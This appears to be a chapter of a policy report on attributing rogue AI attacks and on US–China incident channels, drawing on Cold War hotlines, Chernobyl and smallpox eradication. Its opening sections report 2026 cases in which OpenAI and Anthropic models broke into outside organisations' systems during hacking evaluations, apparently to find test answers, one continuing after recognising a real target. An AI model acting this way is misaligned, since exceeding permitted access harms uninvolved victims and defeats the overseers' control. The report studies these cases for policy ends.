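In July 2026, Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data, had to trace a real attack by AI agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system that had run the whole operation. The company's staff had used AI to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions in hours instead of days. They had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. They suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model that had none.

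Both suggestions were consistent with a human attacker using a model as a tool. On 20 July, when the culprit was still publicly unknown, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the case as one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent.

OpenAI discovered that its own models were behind the attack. On 19 July an alert flagged suspicious activity in the company's systems, and a day later its investigators connected this to Hugging Face. They told Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models, including one it had not released, had broken in during an internal test of their hacking abilities to look for the answers to the test.

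The company had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. When another security problem came up in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI had tools for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not been running them on these tests. It later found that they would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

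OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. The models could reach the internet although Anthropic had told them they couldn't, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three stopped. Anthropic notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July and went public three days later. It reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

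In the third case, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and spent the following days checking that the weakness it described was real. The prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator first heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

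| Victim | Break-in | Developer identified it | Developer told the victim | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | About 10 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July, to the two it reached | Up to about 3 months |
| Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. But Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids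 full public glare* (2026).

The developers of these models could stop them once they knew what was happening, so none was a rogue AI in the full sense. But the incidents are the best evidence available on how people find the source of an attack by AI agents. In every case the developer identified its own model from records that no victim could see. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to investigate, but it could establish only that an AI was responsible. A rogue AI that had copied itself out of its developer's systems might leave no such records of what it did next.

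### Would a rival government have believed it?

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry on 11 July instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have seen signs of a very capable AI attacker with no known owner. If Beijing had asked Washington about it on 15 July, American officials would have sincerely denied any involvement, because OpenAI itself did not know until 20 July. Less than a week after that denial, they would have had to explain that an American company was responsible and that its model had only been trying to cheat in a test. OpenAI has had a contract with the Pentagon since 2025, which would have made this explanation harder to believe.

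There would still have been good reasons to believe OpenAI's account. Admitting responsibility exposed OpenAI to investigations by state attorneys general and demands for hearings from members of Congress, as Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts. Five days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had published its finding that an AI ran the attack, so it cannot have tailored that finding to OpenAI's account. Spies would have little use for the answers to a test. Anthropic's disclosure nine days after OpenAI's also made such an accident seem more plausible.

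In the worked example's terms, a victim's own logs are a clue that the other side would find hard to fake. The developer's logs, which contain most of the evidence about intent, are much easier to doubt. OpenAI brought in three outside organisations. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked its account of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. All three are American, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder how freely they would contradict an American company on a matter of national security.

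American politicians had doubts too. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs in August, and in a letter of 2 September he called the company's reply insufficient and complained that it had not released them (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A week later the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published a letter that accused OpenAI's agents of a wider campaign than the company had first disclosed, and cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. If legislators in OpenAI's own country could not get the records they wanted, Chinese investigators would probably have failed too. They would also have had difficulty examining the model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

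The actual Chinese reaction is only partly informative. In *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, published on 23 July in the state-run newspaper Global Times, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) accepted that a rogue agent was to blame and quoted experts who argued that AI risks call for international cooperation. They also reported a detail that flattered China, which was that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to analyse the attack after American models refused to help because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. China had nothing to lose by believing OpenAI here, since the victim was American and the story embarrassed an American company.

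China responds differently when it is the one accused. In September, American agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had systematically copied the abilities of American models. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, acknowledged not having read the reports but urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In a post discussed by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster asked whether the United States shouldn't investigate its own AI companies and have them independently audited before asking China to restrict its models.

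The two governments might also start with different estimates. The Center for American Progress thinks Chinese leaders probably see an American company, rushing a model out under commercial pressure, as the most likely source of an uncontrollable AI. Suppose Beijing therefore began at 0.4 in the worked example and Washington at 0.2. The same two clues, each multiplying the odds by only 1.5, would bring Beijing to 0.6 and Washington to 0.36. Beijing would then offer to cooperate and Washington would refuse. If the AI had escaped from a Chinese company, Beijing would have the harder job of persuading, and Americans in the RAND exercise often suspected China first.

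Governments could try to change these starting points before a crisis. The Center for American Progress proposed that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the technical details of the Hugging Face attack and take their questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thinks that honestly showing China what Americans are seeing would be a powerful way to influence it. A government that had studied one accident in detail would find the next one easier to believe. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports Christopher LaRoche's warning that either country could misread a technical event as an attack as long as the two have no shared criteria for reporting incidents.

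But a detailed account of a real accident would also help anyone who wanted to fake one. Before July 2026, a government caught hacking a rival could hardly have claimed that an AI had escaped from one of its laboratories. Now that such an escape has happened in public, any government can make that claim, and one whose AI really did escape will find it harder to prove that it is telling the truth.

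Beijing would probably have accepted within a few weeks that an OpenAI model was the attacker. It is much less certain that it would have accepted that no American official wanted the attack, especially after a death toll like the one in the RAND scenario. It would also have had to decide on very little evidence, because the agents in that scenario had spread around the world within a week, while OpenAI published its full technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility.

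## Warning a rival: the Moscow–Washington hotline and the AI incident channel

Investigators may need weeks to trace an attack, but the government of the country where it started might know the source within days. If that government promptly tells its rival, the rival gains time to react and better evidence than any later explanation would provide.

The government that put the chance of a rogue AI at 0.2 needed to reach 0.57 before it should cooperate. Its rival might call to admit that an AI has escaped from a laboratory. If the call comes before the victim has noticed anything wrong, it might be six times as likely if the story is true as if it is false, because an attacker would seldom expose itself that way. That alone would raise the probability to 0.6. If the call comes only after the victim has traced the attack to the rival's territory, a guilty government would be almost as likely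 to make it as an innocent one. If the call is only 1.2 times as likely when the story is true, the probability rises to just 0.23. These numbers are illustrative.

Such a warning needs five things to work. The two governments must agree on a trigger, the kind of event that one reports to the other. Someone on the sending side must have the authority to report it. The receiving side must have someone on duty who can reach the people able to act. The receiver must be able to tell that the message is genuine, and both sides should know what happens next.

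### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union had almost no way to communicate quickly and privately during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way out. It took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full, because the American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encrypt it and send it in parts. Before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with harsher terms. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that his embassy handed its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. On 28 October Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, which was fast but public.

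American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened on 30 August. The link carried typed messages by teletype, though it is often remembered as a red telephone. Written messages gave leaders time to think, and translating them was less error-prone than interpreting live speech. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and a radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. Each government promised to keep its end working at all times and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators on both sides sent test messages around the clock.

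The hotline's operators scrambled each message with a tape of random characters that they never used again. Each government made the tapes for its own messages, and its embassy delivered copies in the other capital. Anyone without a copy could not read or forge a message. The method also meant that neither side had to show the other its best cipher machines.

The memorandum provided for use of the hotline "in time of emergency" and left the leaders to judge what counted as an emergency. It did not cover what either leader should do after reading a message.

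The link had its first real test on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent President Johnson a message. Robert McNamara, then the US defence secretary, later recalled that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and that officers had to extend the line to the White House that morning. The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin what the aircraft were for, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the link to threaten military action unless Israel stopped advancing in Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

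Johnson's message about the Liberty is probably the closest precedent for a warning about a rogue AI. Soviet forces could see the aircraft and might have concluded that the United States was entering the war. The explanation arrived while it could still prevent that mistake. The Soviets could also check it easily by watching whether the aircraft attacked or turned back.

The hotline mattered less in the war of October 1973. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used it on 23 October to accuse Israel of breaking a ceasefire. But the next night he threatened to send in Soviet forces alone if the Americans would not act jointly, and this message, his most alarming, reached Washington through Dobrynin, who read it out over an ordinary telephone. American officials responded by raising the alert level of their forces worldwide, and they did not use the hotline to explain the alert to Moscow. A hotline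 doesn't guarantee that leaders will use it when they are deliberately putting pressure on each other.

### Agreeing in advance what to report

In September 1971 the two governments agreed on some of what the memorandum had left out. Each promised to tell the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could set off a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The country that owned the weapon had to do everything it could to disable or destroy it. Each would also report unidentified objects on its warning radars, or interference with its warning systems, if these might lead to war. Each would announce in advance any test of a missile that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

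Much of this could carry over to AI. The duty to report unexplained incidents is particularly useful, because a government doesn't have to know what happened before it calls. The duty to disable one's own weapon is harder to apply to AI, because a lost bomb is one object to find, whereas an escaped AI may have many copies on other people's machines.

The agreement did not cover every dangerous error. On 9 November 1979, training data got into American warning computers and made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive missile attack. Officers found the mistake within minutes, but the story reached the press, and Brezhnev then wrote to President Carter to complain. The 1971 agreement arguably didn't require the Americans to report the error, because it arose inside their own system and involved no unidentified object or outside interference. Negotiators who write an AI trigger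 will have the same trouble foreseeing how things might go wrong.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which began work the following spring. The American center is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry. Their officers work around the clock, but they mostly exchange routine notices, at first of missile launches and later also of the inspections and weapons data that arms treaties required. They don't need a president's approval for each message. When Russia suspended its part in the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. The routine exchange seems to have continued even when a summit would have been impossible.

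The centres also provide a precedent for handling incidents on computer networks. The United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use them for questions about cyberattacks. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used this arrangement to warn Moscow against interfering. Russia continued to deny interfering. The line worked technically, but a channel for clearing up misunderstandings is of limited use when one side is responsible and intends to keep denying it.

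### Chernobyl and the Norwegian rocket

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Moscow did not alert foreign governments. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radiation on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected their own plant. After ruling that out, they checked the wind direction and asked Moscow, where officials said they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences that evening, almost three days after the explosion, and Mikhail Gorbachev did not address the public about it until 14 May.

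The Soviet Union had a working hotline to Washington during the Chernobyl disaster, but no clear duty to use it, because the 1971 agreement covered weapons and not power stations. The plant's managers had also played down the damage in their reports to Moscow, so the leadership didn't at first know how bad it was. Officials who did know were used to keeping such things secret.

A government that has had an accident may think it sensible to keep quiet. Suppose admitting the accident would do it 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and exposed secrets, while being caught hiding it would do 60. If the government considers nothing else, it will keep quiet whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below one in six. If an agreement made such reports normal and cut the harm from admission to 4, the government would keep quiet only when it thought the chance was below one in fifteen. These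 figures are invented, but the Soviet government did help change the rules in this direction. By the end of September 1986, an international conference had adopted a convention that requires governments to report reactor accidents that could spread harmful radiation to other countries. The convention came into force a month later.

An AI accident would be more tempting to hide than Chernobyl was. Radiation can be traced back along the wind, and Swedish scientists could tell from the particles that they came from a reactor. An escaped AI might attack through machines in a dozen countries, and its developer could reasonably hope that nobody would ever connect the attack with the laboratory.

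A government can also send its warning properly and still fail to prevent an alarm. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached Russia's early-warning radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile fired by an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with military commanders, for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia and fell into the sea near Spitsbergen after about 24 minutes. Some specialists doubt that the danger was as great as Yeltsin made it sound, but they don't dispute that the notice failed to reach the radar crews.

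Norway had a trigger, a sender with authority and a genuine message, and it sent its warning in good time, but the warning did not get from one office of the Russian government to another. An American warning about an escaped model could likewise get stuck in China's foreign ministry while the engineers who protect Chinese networks were still trying to work out who was attacking.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

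The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. Chinese officials did not answer calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, for hours after the collision.

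Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotline with China, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In August 2022, China cut off several kinds of military talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The following February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister. China refused, and its defence ministry said the shootdown was irresponsible and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two governments resumed military talks only after their presidents met in November 2023.

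Beijing is reluctant for several reasons. American ships and aircraft patrol close to the Chinese coast, and China would like them to leave. A reliable line would make these patrols safer for the Americans, who might then carry out more of them. People often compare this to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. Beijing also uses silence as a signal, as the statement about the balloon shows, so answering the phone becomes a concession. Americans, by contrast, tend to think a line is most useful when relations are bad.

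Chinese officials may also be unable to answer. They rarely speak for the government before the Communist Party's leaders have settled on a position, which takes time when nobody yet knows the facts. Xi Jinping has concentrated power, so fewer people may now have to agree, but officials are probably even less willing to say anything Xi has not approved.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI. American patrols are a policy that China wants to stop, whereas neither government wants its models to escape. China might well receive more warnings than it sends, because American companies have the strongest models. But Chinese officials could suspect that a warning line would let American companies take more risks and apologise afterwards. Lack of authority would be as big a problem as before, and perhaps a bigger one. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*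 (2026) reports that, according to American and Chinese experts, if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports that their proposals included a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

### The agreement of September 2026

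On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, adds that the Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal and that by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted.

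Both governments announced an agreement at the end of the summit. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not use it.

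The difference is probably only in vocabulary, but an official who read "super intelligence" literally, as AI that far surpasses people, could argue that an ordinary coding agent loose on a foreign network was not an SI incident.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. An AI attack on military networks might fall under either arrangement, so officials would have to know which channel to use.

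Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel in a speech in New York on 10 November. It would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also wanted the wider dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes found that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent called their agreement that military AI decisions should involve humans a major achievement of the trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,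 2026).

| What a warning needs | Washington and Moscow | AI incident channel, mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Emergency" in 1963, specific nuclear events from 1971 | "Serious" incidents involving a country's own models |
| Sender with authority | Heads of government, and duty officers from 1988 | Either government, with no office named |
| Staffed receiver | Terminals open day and night | No staffing published |
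| Proof of origin | Secret tapes, delivered by embassies | No method published |
| Next step | From 1971, the owner tries to disable the weapon | Nothing published |

The hotline was useful in 1967 even though its founders had also left much unsettled. But they had published the cable's route and the rules for its tapes ten weeks before it opened, and both sides knew what kind of emergency it was for.

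### What would count as an incident

A trigger that is too sensitive produces so many alerts that nobody reads them, while one that is too strict produces them too late to help. Whether the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would trigger an alert depends on the wording. All of them would qualify if the test were whether a model had entered an outside organisation's systems without permission, but none would if the test were whether the developer had lost the ability to stop the model.

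Bessent's phrase about a country's own models leaves out some dangerous cases. If criminals in a third country modified a Chinese open-weight model and lost control of it, Beijing might no longer consider it a Chinese model, and might not know about it. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined China discovering that a laboratory in another country had trained an advanced AI that was amassing money on stock markets and trying to break into critical infrastructure. China would have good reason to call Washington, but a rule limited to its own models would not require the call. The 1971 agreement handled this better by including unidentified objects.

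The governments may also disagree about which incidents are serious. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that China sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want a warning about an American AI agent flooding Chinese social media with political messages, even though few Americans would treat that as a national emergency.

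Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a threshold works only if someone has the data to tell when an incident crosses it. They also want the definition to cover patterns of incidents. Otherwise, a rogue AI might spread quietly through twenty small thefts of computing time in different countries, each below the threshold. The most practical trigger would be one that officials can apply without knowing the cause or the AI's intentions. For instance, a government might have to call its rival when a model has run outside its developer's systems for more than an hour and the developer cannot account for every copy.

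### Who would send the warning, and who would receive it

The American government can report only what it knows, and in 2026 the companies knew first. After recording the Medicare break-in, OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell the responsible Australian agency. If it took as long to tell a Chinese victim, and told Washington no earlier, the channel would carry the news just as late even if it were perfectly staffed. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring AI companies to report incidents to a government agency, which would then help change their safety procedures. Such a law would improve the channel more than better equipment would. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the American proposal.

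Someone must then decide to tell China. A president would want to consult lawyers, intelligence agencies and the company, all of whom could give reasons to wait. If the two governments had agreed on the form of a first notice, duty officers like those in the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers could send it within minutes and leave politically sensitive explanations for later. The notice might contain only the time, the type of model and the networks affected.

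Choosing who should receive warnings is complicated because Bessent and He are economic officials. Their ministries are a natural place to negotiate, but an odd place to station people who respond to cyberattacks at any hour. The two governments held an earlier dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, led by White House and State Department officials for the United States and by the foreign ministry for China. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that this channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because of how it was staffed. Permanent officials would give the new channel a better chance of lasting beyond January 2029.

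Regular use would help too. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary line that officials maintain through routine exchanges of technical information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. But China stopped these talks, among others, in August 2022. Routine contact probably makes a first call less awkward, but it can't prevent a leader from ordering officials not to answer. Sun Chenghao, a security researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful, and told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities, and does not depend on strategic trust.

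### Believing the message and acting on it

The teletype operators of 1963 had to worry about eavesdroppers and forgers, and a rogue AI could be both. It might imitate an official's voice on the telephone, or break into the computers that handle the channel and send a false message that everything was under control. Encrypting messages with random tapes that embassies carry by hand would still work well, provided the machines using them have no connection to the internet. It would also be wise to have a second route, such as a diplomat who confirms the message in person at the ministry.

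China could confirm that a warning came from Washington and still not know whether it was true. It would be more likely to believe a warning that it could check for itself. If the Americans listed addresses that the AI was using and traces it left behind, Chinese engineers could search their own networks for them within hours. If Washington said only that an attack was unintended, China would have a sincere statement that it couldn't test, as it would have had in July 2026.

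The hardest part is agreeing on what to do after a warning. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice. Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that makes each side's behaviour easier to understand, and notes that it has no means of enforcement or verification. The 1963 hotline had neither, so the channel could still be useful. But in his message about the Liberty, Johnson asked Kosygin only to let the right parties know what the aircraft were doing, whereas a government warning of a rogue AI might ask its rival to cut off some of its own networks within hours.

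At a minimum, the country whose model had escaped could promise to start shutting down the copies it can reach and to send updates at fixed times. The country being warned could promise to report what it finds and, if there is time, to explain any unusual military or network measures before taking them. Without promises like these, even an honest warning could make things worse. Chinese commanders who heard that an American AI was loose might cut their networks off from the outside world and put their forces on higher alert, and American intelligence officers who saw this would have to decide whether China was protecting itself or preparing to attack.

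## Pooling resources against a common enemy: smallpox eradication

For more than a decade, the United States and the Soviet Union gave staff, money and vaccine to a single campaign to eradicate smallpox. The most common form of the disease killed about a third of the people who caught it. The historian Erez Manela, in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010), puts smallpox deaths in the twentieth century at about 300 million, more than twice the toll of all the century's wars. Manela calls the campaign arguably the most successful case of superpower collaboration in the Cold War.

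### A Soviet idea and an American change of mind

At the World Health Organization's (WHO) yearly assembly in Minneapolis in 1958, Soviet deputy health minister Viktor Zhdanov quoted Thomas Jefferson, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide, and offered 25 million doses of vaccine. The Soviet Union had stayed away for most of the previous ten years. Eradication would also help the Soviet Union, which had stopped the disease at home by 1936 but still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because smallpox kept coming in from Afghanistan and Iran.

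The assembly unanimously approved smallpox eradication in 1959 but gave it almost no money or staff. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* is a chapter of the WHO's official history, which the campaign's later head, Donald Henderson, wrote with four colleagues. It reports that smallpox received 0.6% of the money available to the WHO between 1960 and 1966. For several years, the only full-time staff were one medical officer and a secretary.

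Most of the attention went to malaria. The United States had backed a WHO campaign against malaria since 1955, and the Soviet Union had no part in it. Manela sees Zhdanov's smallpox proposal as a bid to seize the initiative, and American delegates stayed conspicuously silent about it. For about six years, the two superpowers backed the eradication of different diseases.

By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was failing, and the war in Vietnam was hurting America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a cheap and uncontroversial way to show goodwill, and in May 1965 he pledged American support for ending smallpox within a decade. At home, officials defended such health programmes as a way to fight communism, which they thought grew out of poverty and disease. The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to agree on their reasons for fighting smallpox in order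 to cooperate.

Neither superpower was especially generous. In May 1966 the WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, asked for $2.4 million for smallpox in the next year's budget, though he privately doubted that eradication was possible. The Americans proposed about $1.4 million, and the Soviet delegation supported a French proposal of about $1 million. Both proposals failed, and the full sum passed with two votes to spare.

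Henderson, an epidemiologist at the American government's Communicable Disease Center (CDC), took charge of an "intensified" campaign that began in January 1967. Soviet officials objected to an American head because eradication had been their idea. But one of Henderson's strongest supporters inside the WHO was Karel Raška, from communist Czechoslovakia. The following May, the head of the Soviet delegation told Henderson that his government had checked him out and would support him fully.

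### Finding each case and vaccinating around it

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every affected country within four or five years. In 1964 a committee of experts raised the target to everyone. But the number of vaccinations could be a very misleading measure of coverage. According to *Smallpox*, health workers in India and in West and Central Africa gave more vaccinations than there were people in the census, yet the disease kept spreading because much of the vaccine was poor. Some people also received several vaccinations while others received none.

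Henderson's programme kept mass vaccination but added surveillance. Clinics reported suspected cases every week, and a team visited each outbreak to trace the source of the infection. The team isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them, a method now known as ring vaccination. William Foege, an American doctor, had tried it in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, when there was too little vaccine to cover everyone. The method worked because smallpox spread fairly slowly, mostly through close contact, and died out if it could not infect anyone new.

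Two simple inventions also helped. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, and a two-pronged needle let workers vaccinate people with little training and less vaccine.

In West and Central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years. India took until 1975, and Ethiopia until 1976. In October 1977, Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, became the last person to catch the disease naturally.

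Governments then had to be convinced that smallpox was gone before they would stop vaccinating. *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, describes how the WHO persuaded them. The WHO waited at least two years after a country's last known case and then sent a commission of independent scientists, including some of the most sceptical. Indonesia told its commission in 1974 that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most later hosts did the same. Twenty-two commissions visited 63 countries. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

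China ended smallpox within its borders in about 1961, without help from the WHO, which it did not join until the 1970s. For years nobody outside China could be sure the disease was gone, because China published little about it until a WHO team visited in 1978. A great power can do its share of the work alone, but its rivals can't relax their own precautions until they can check that the work is done.

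### What each side gave

The figures below come mainly from *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a third chapter of the official history.

| Source of support | Recorded value, 1967–1979 | Main form |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where smallpox was endemic | About $200 million | Local staff and running costs |
| WHO's regular budget | $33.6 million | Advisers, supplies, local expenses |
| United States | $25.0 million | Staff, equipment, cash and some vaccine |
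| Sweden | $15.7 million | Cash, mostly for India and Bangladesh |
| Soviet Union | $8.8 million | Vaccine |

The United States also paid about a third of the WHO's regular budget in 1967, and the Soviet Union about a seventh. If those shares held throughout, the United States funded about $11 million of the WHO's spending on smallpox and the Soviet Union about $5 million.

The table understates the Soviet share. The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, and the United States gave more than 190 million. Donors set the value of the vaccine they gave, at an average of $17 per thousand doses, but it cost $30 to $40 to make in an industrialised country. At that cost, the Soviet doses would have been worth $42 million to $56 million, although this includes doses given in the nine years before the intensified campaign. The Soviet Union had large vaccine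 factories and little foreign currency to spare, so giving vaccine was a sensible way for it to contribute.

The campaign cost about $300 million over 13 years. Every 26 days, the United States now saves as much as it contributed, because it no longer has to guard against smallpox. But the campaign was short of money almost to the end. In February 1976, when Ethiopia had the only known cases in the world, Henderson wrote that funds for the work there would run out in April or May. A state can leave others to pay for a joint effort even when it would benefit enormously from it.

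### Why the rivals could work together

Each side could see what the other was contributing, because vaccine doses could be counted and two WHO reference laboratories tested them. Through this neutral testing, the WHO learned that some Soviet batches were too weak. According to Manela, Henderson told colleagues to settle such problems quietly and never discuss them openly, and he worked with Soviet officials to improve quality control. This discretion let the Soviet Union fix the problem without being humiliated.

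Neither government's help gave the other much it could use in a war. Supplying vaccine revealed nothing about missiles or submarines, and neither country had to open its military sites. Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta even shared the analysis of specimens from the field. Most of the fears that Bucknall and colleagues list for cooperation on AI, such as leaking secrets or strengthening the rival, hardly applied to the exchange of vaccine.

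The WHO let both governments contribute without working for each other. *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Washington think tank CSIS on lessons for the United States and China, says the WHO also brought in other countries. The campaign's staff included people from 73 countries. The study also quotes Manela's argument that, through the WHO, the superpowers could share credit that neither would have ceded to the other.

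The WHO was less neutral than this suggests. Henderson was still paid by the CDC while running the programme. An interviewer for the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2020) put to Manela the common view that since the 1960s rich countries have directed the WHO's work and poor countries have been subject to it. It seems to have been enough for Soviet officials that they had a vote in the WHO and had satisfied themselves about the director.

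That would be difficult to reproduce for AI. No international body has laboratories and field staff for dealing with dangerous AI systems, and the WHO itself has become a subject of dispute between the United States and China. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American officials accused it of favouring China and temporarily stopped funding it, as CSIS recounts. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

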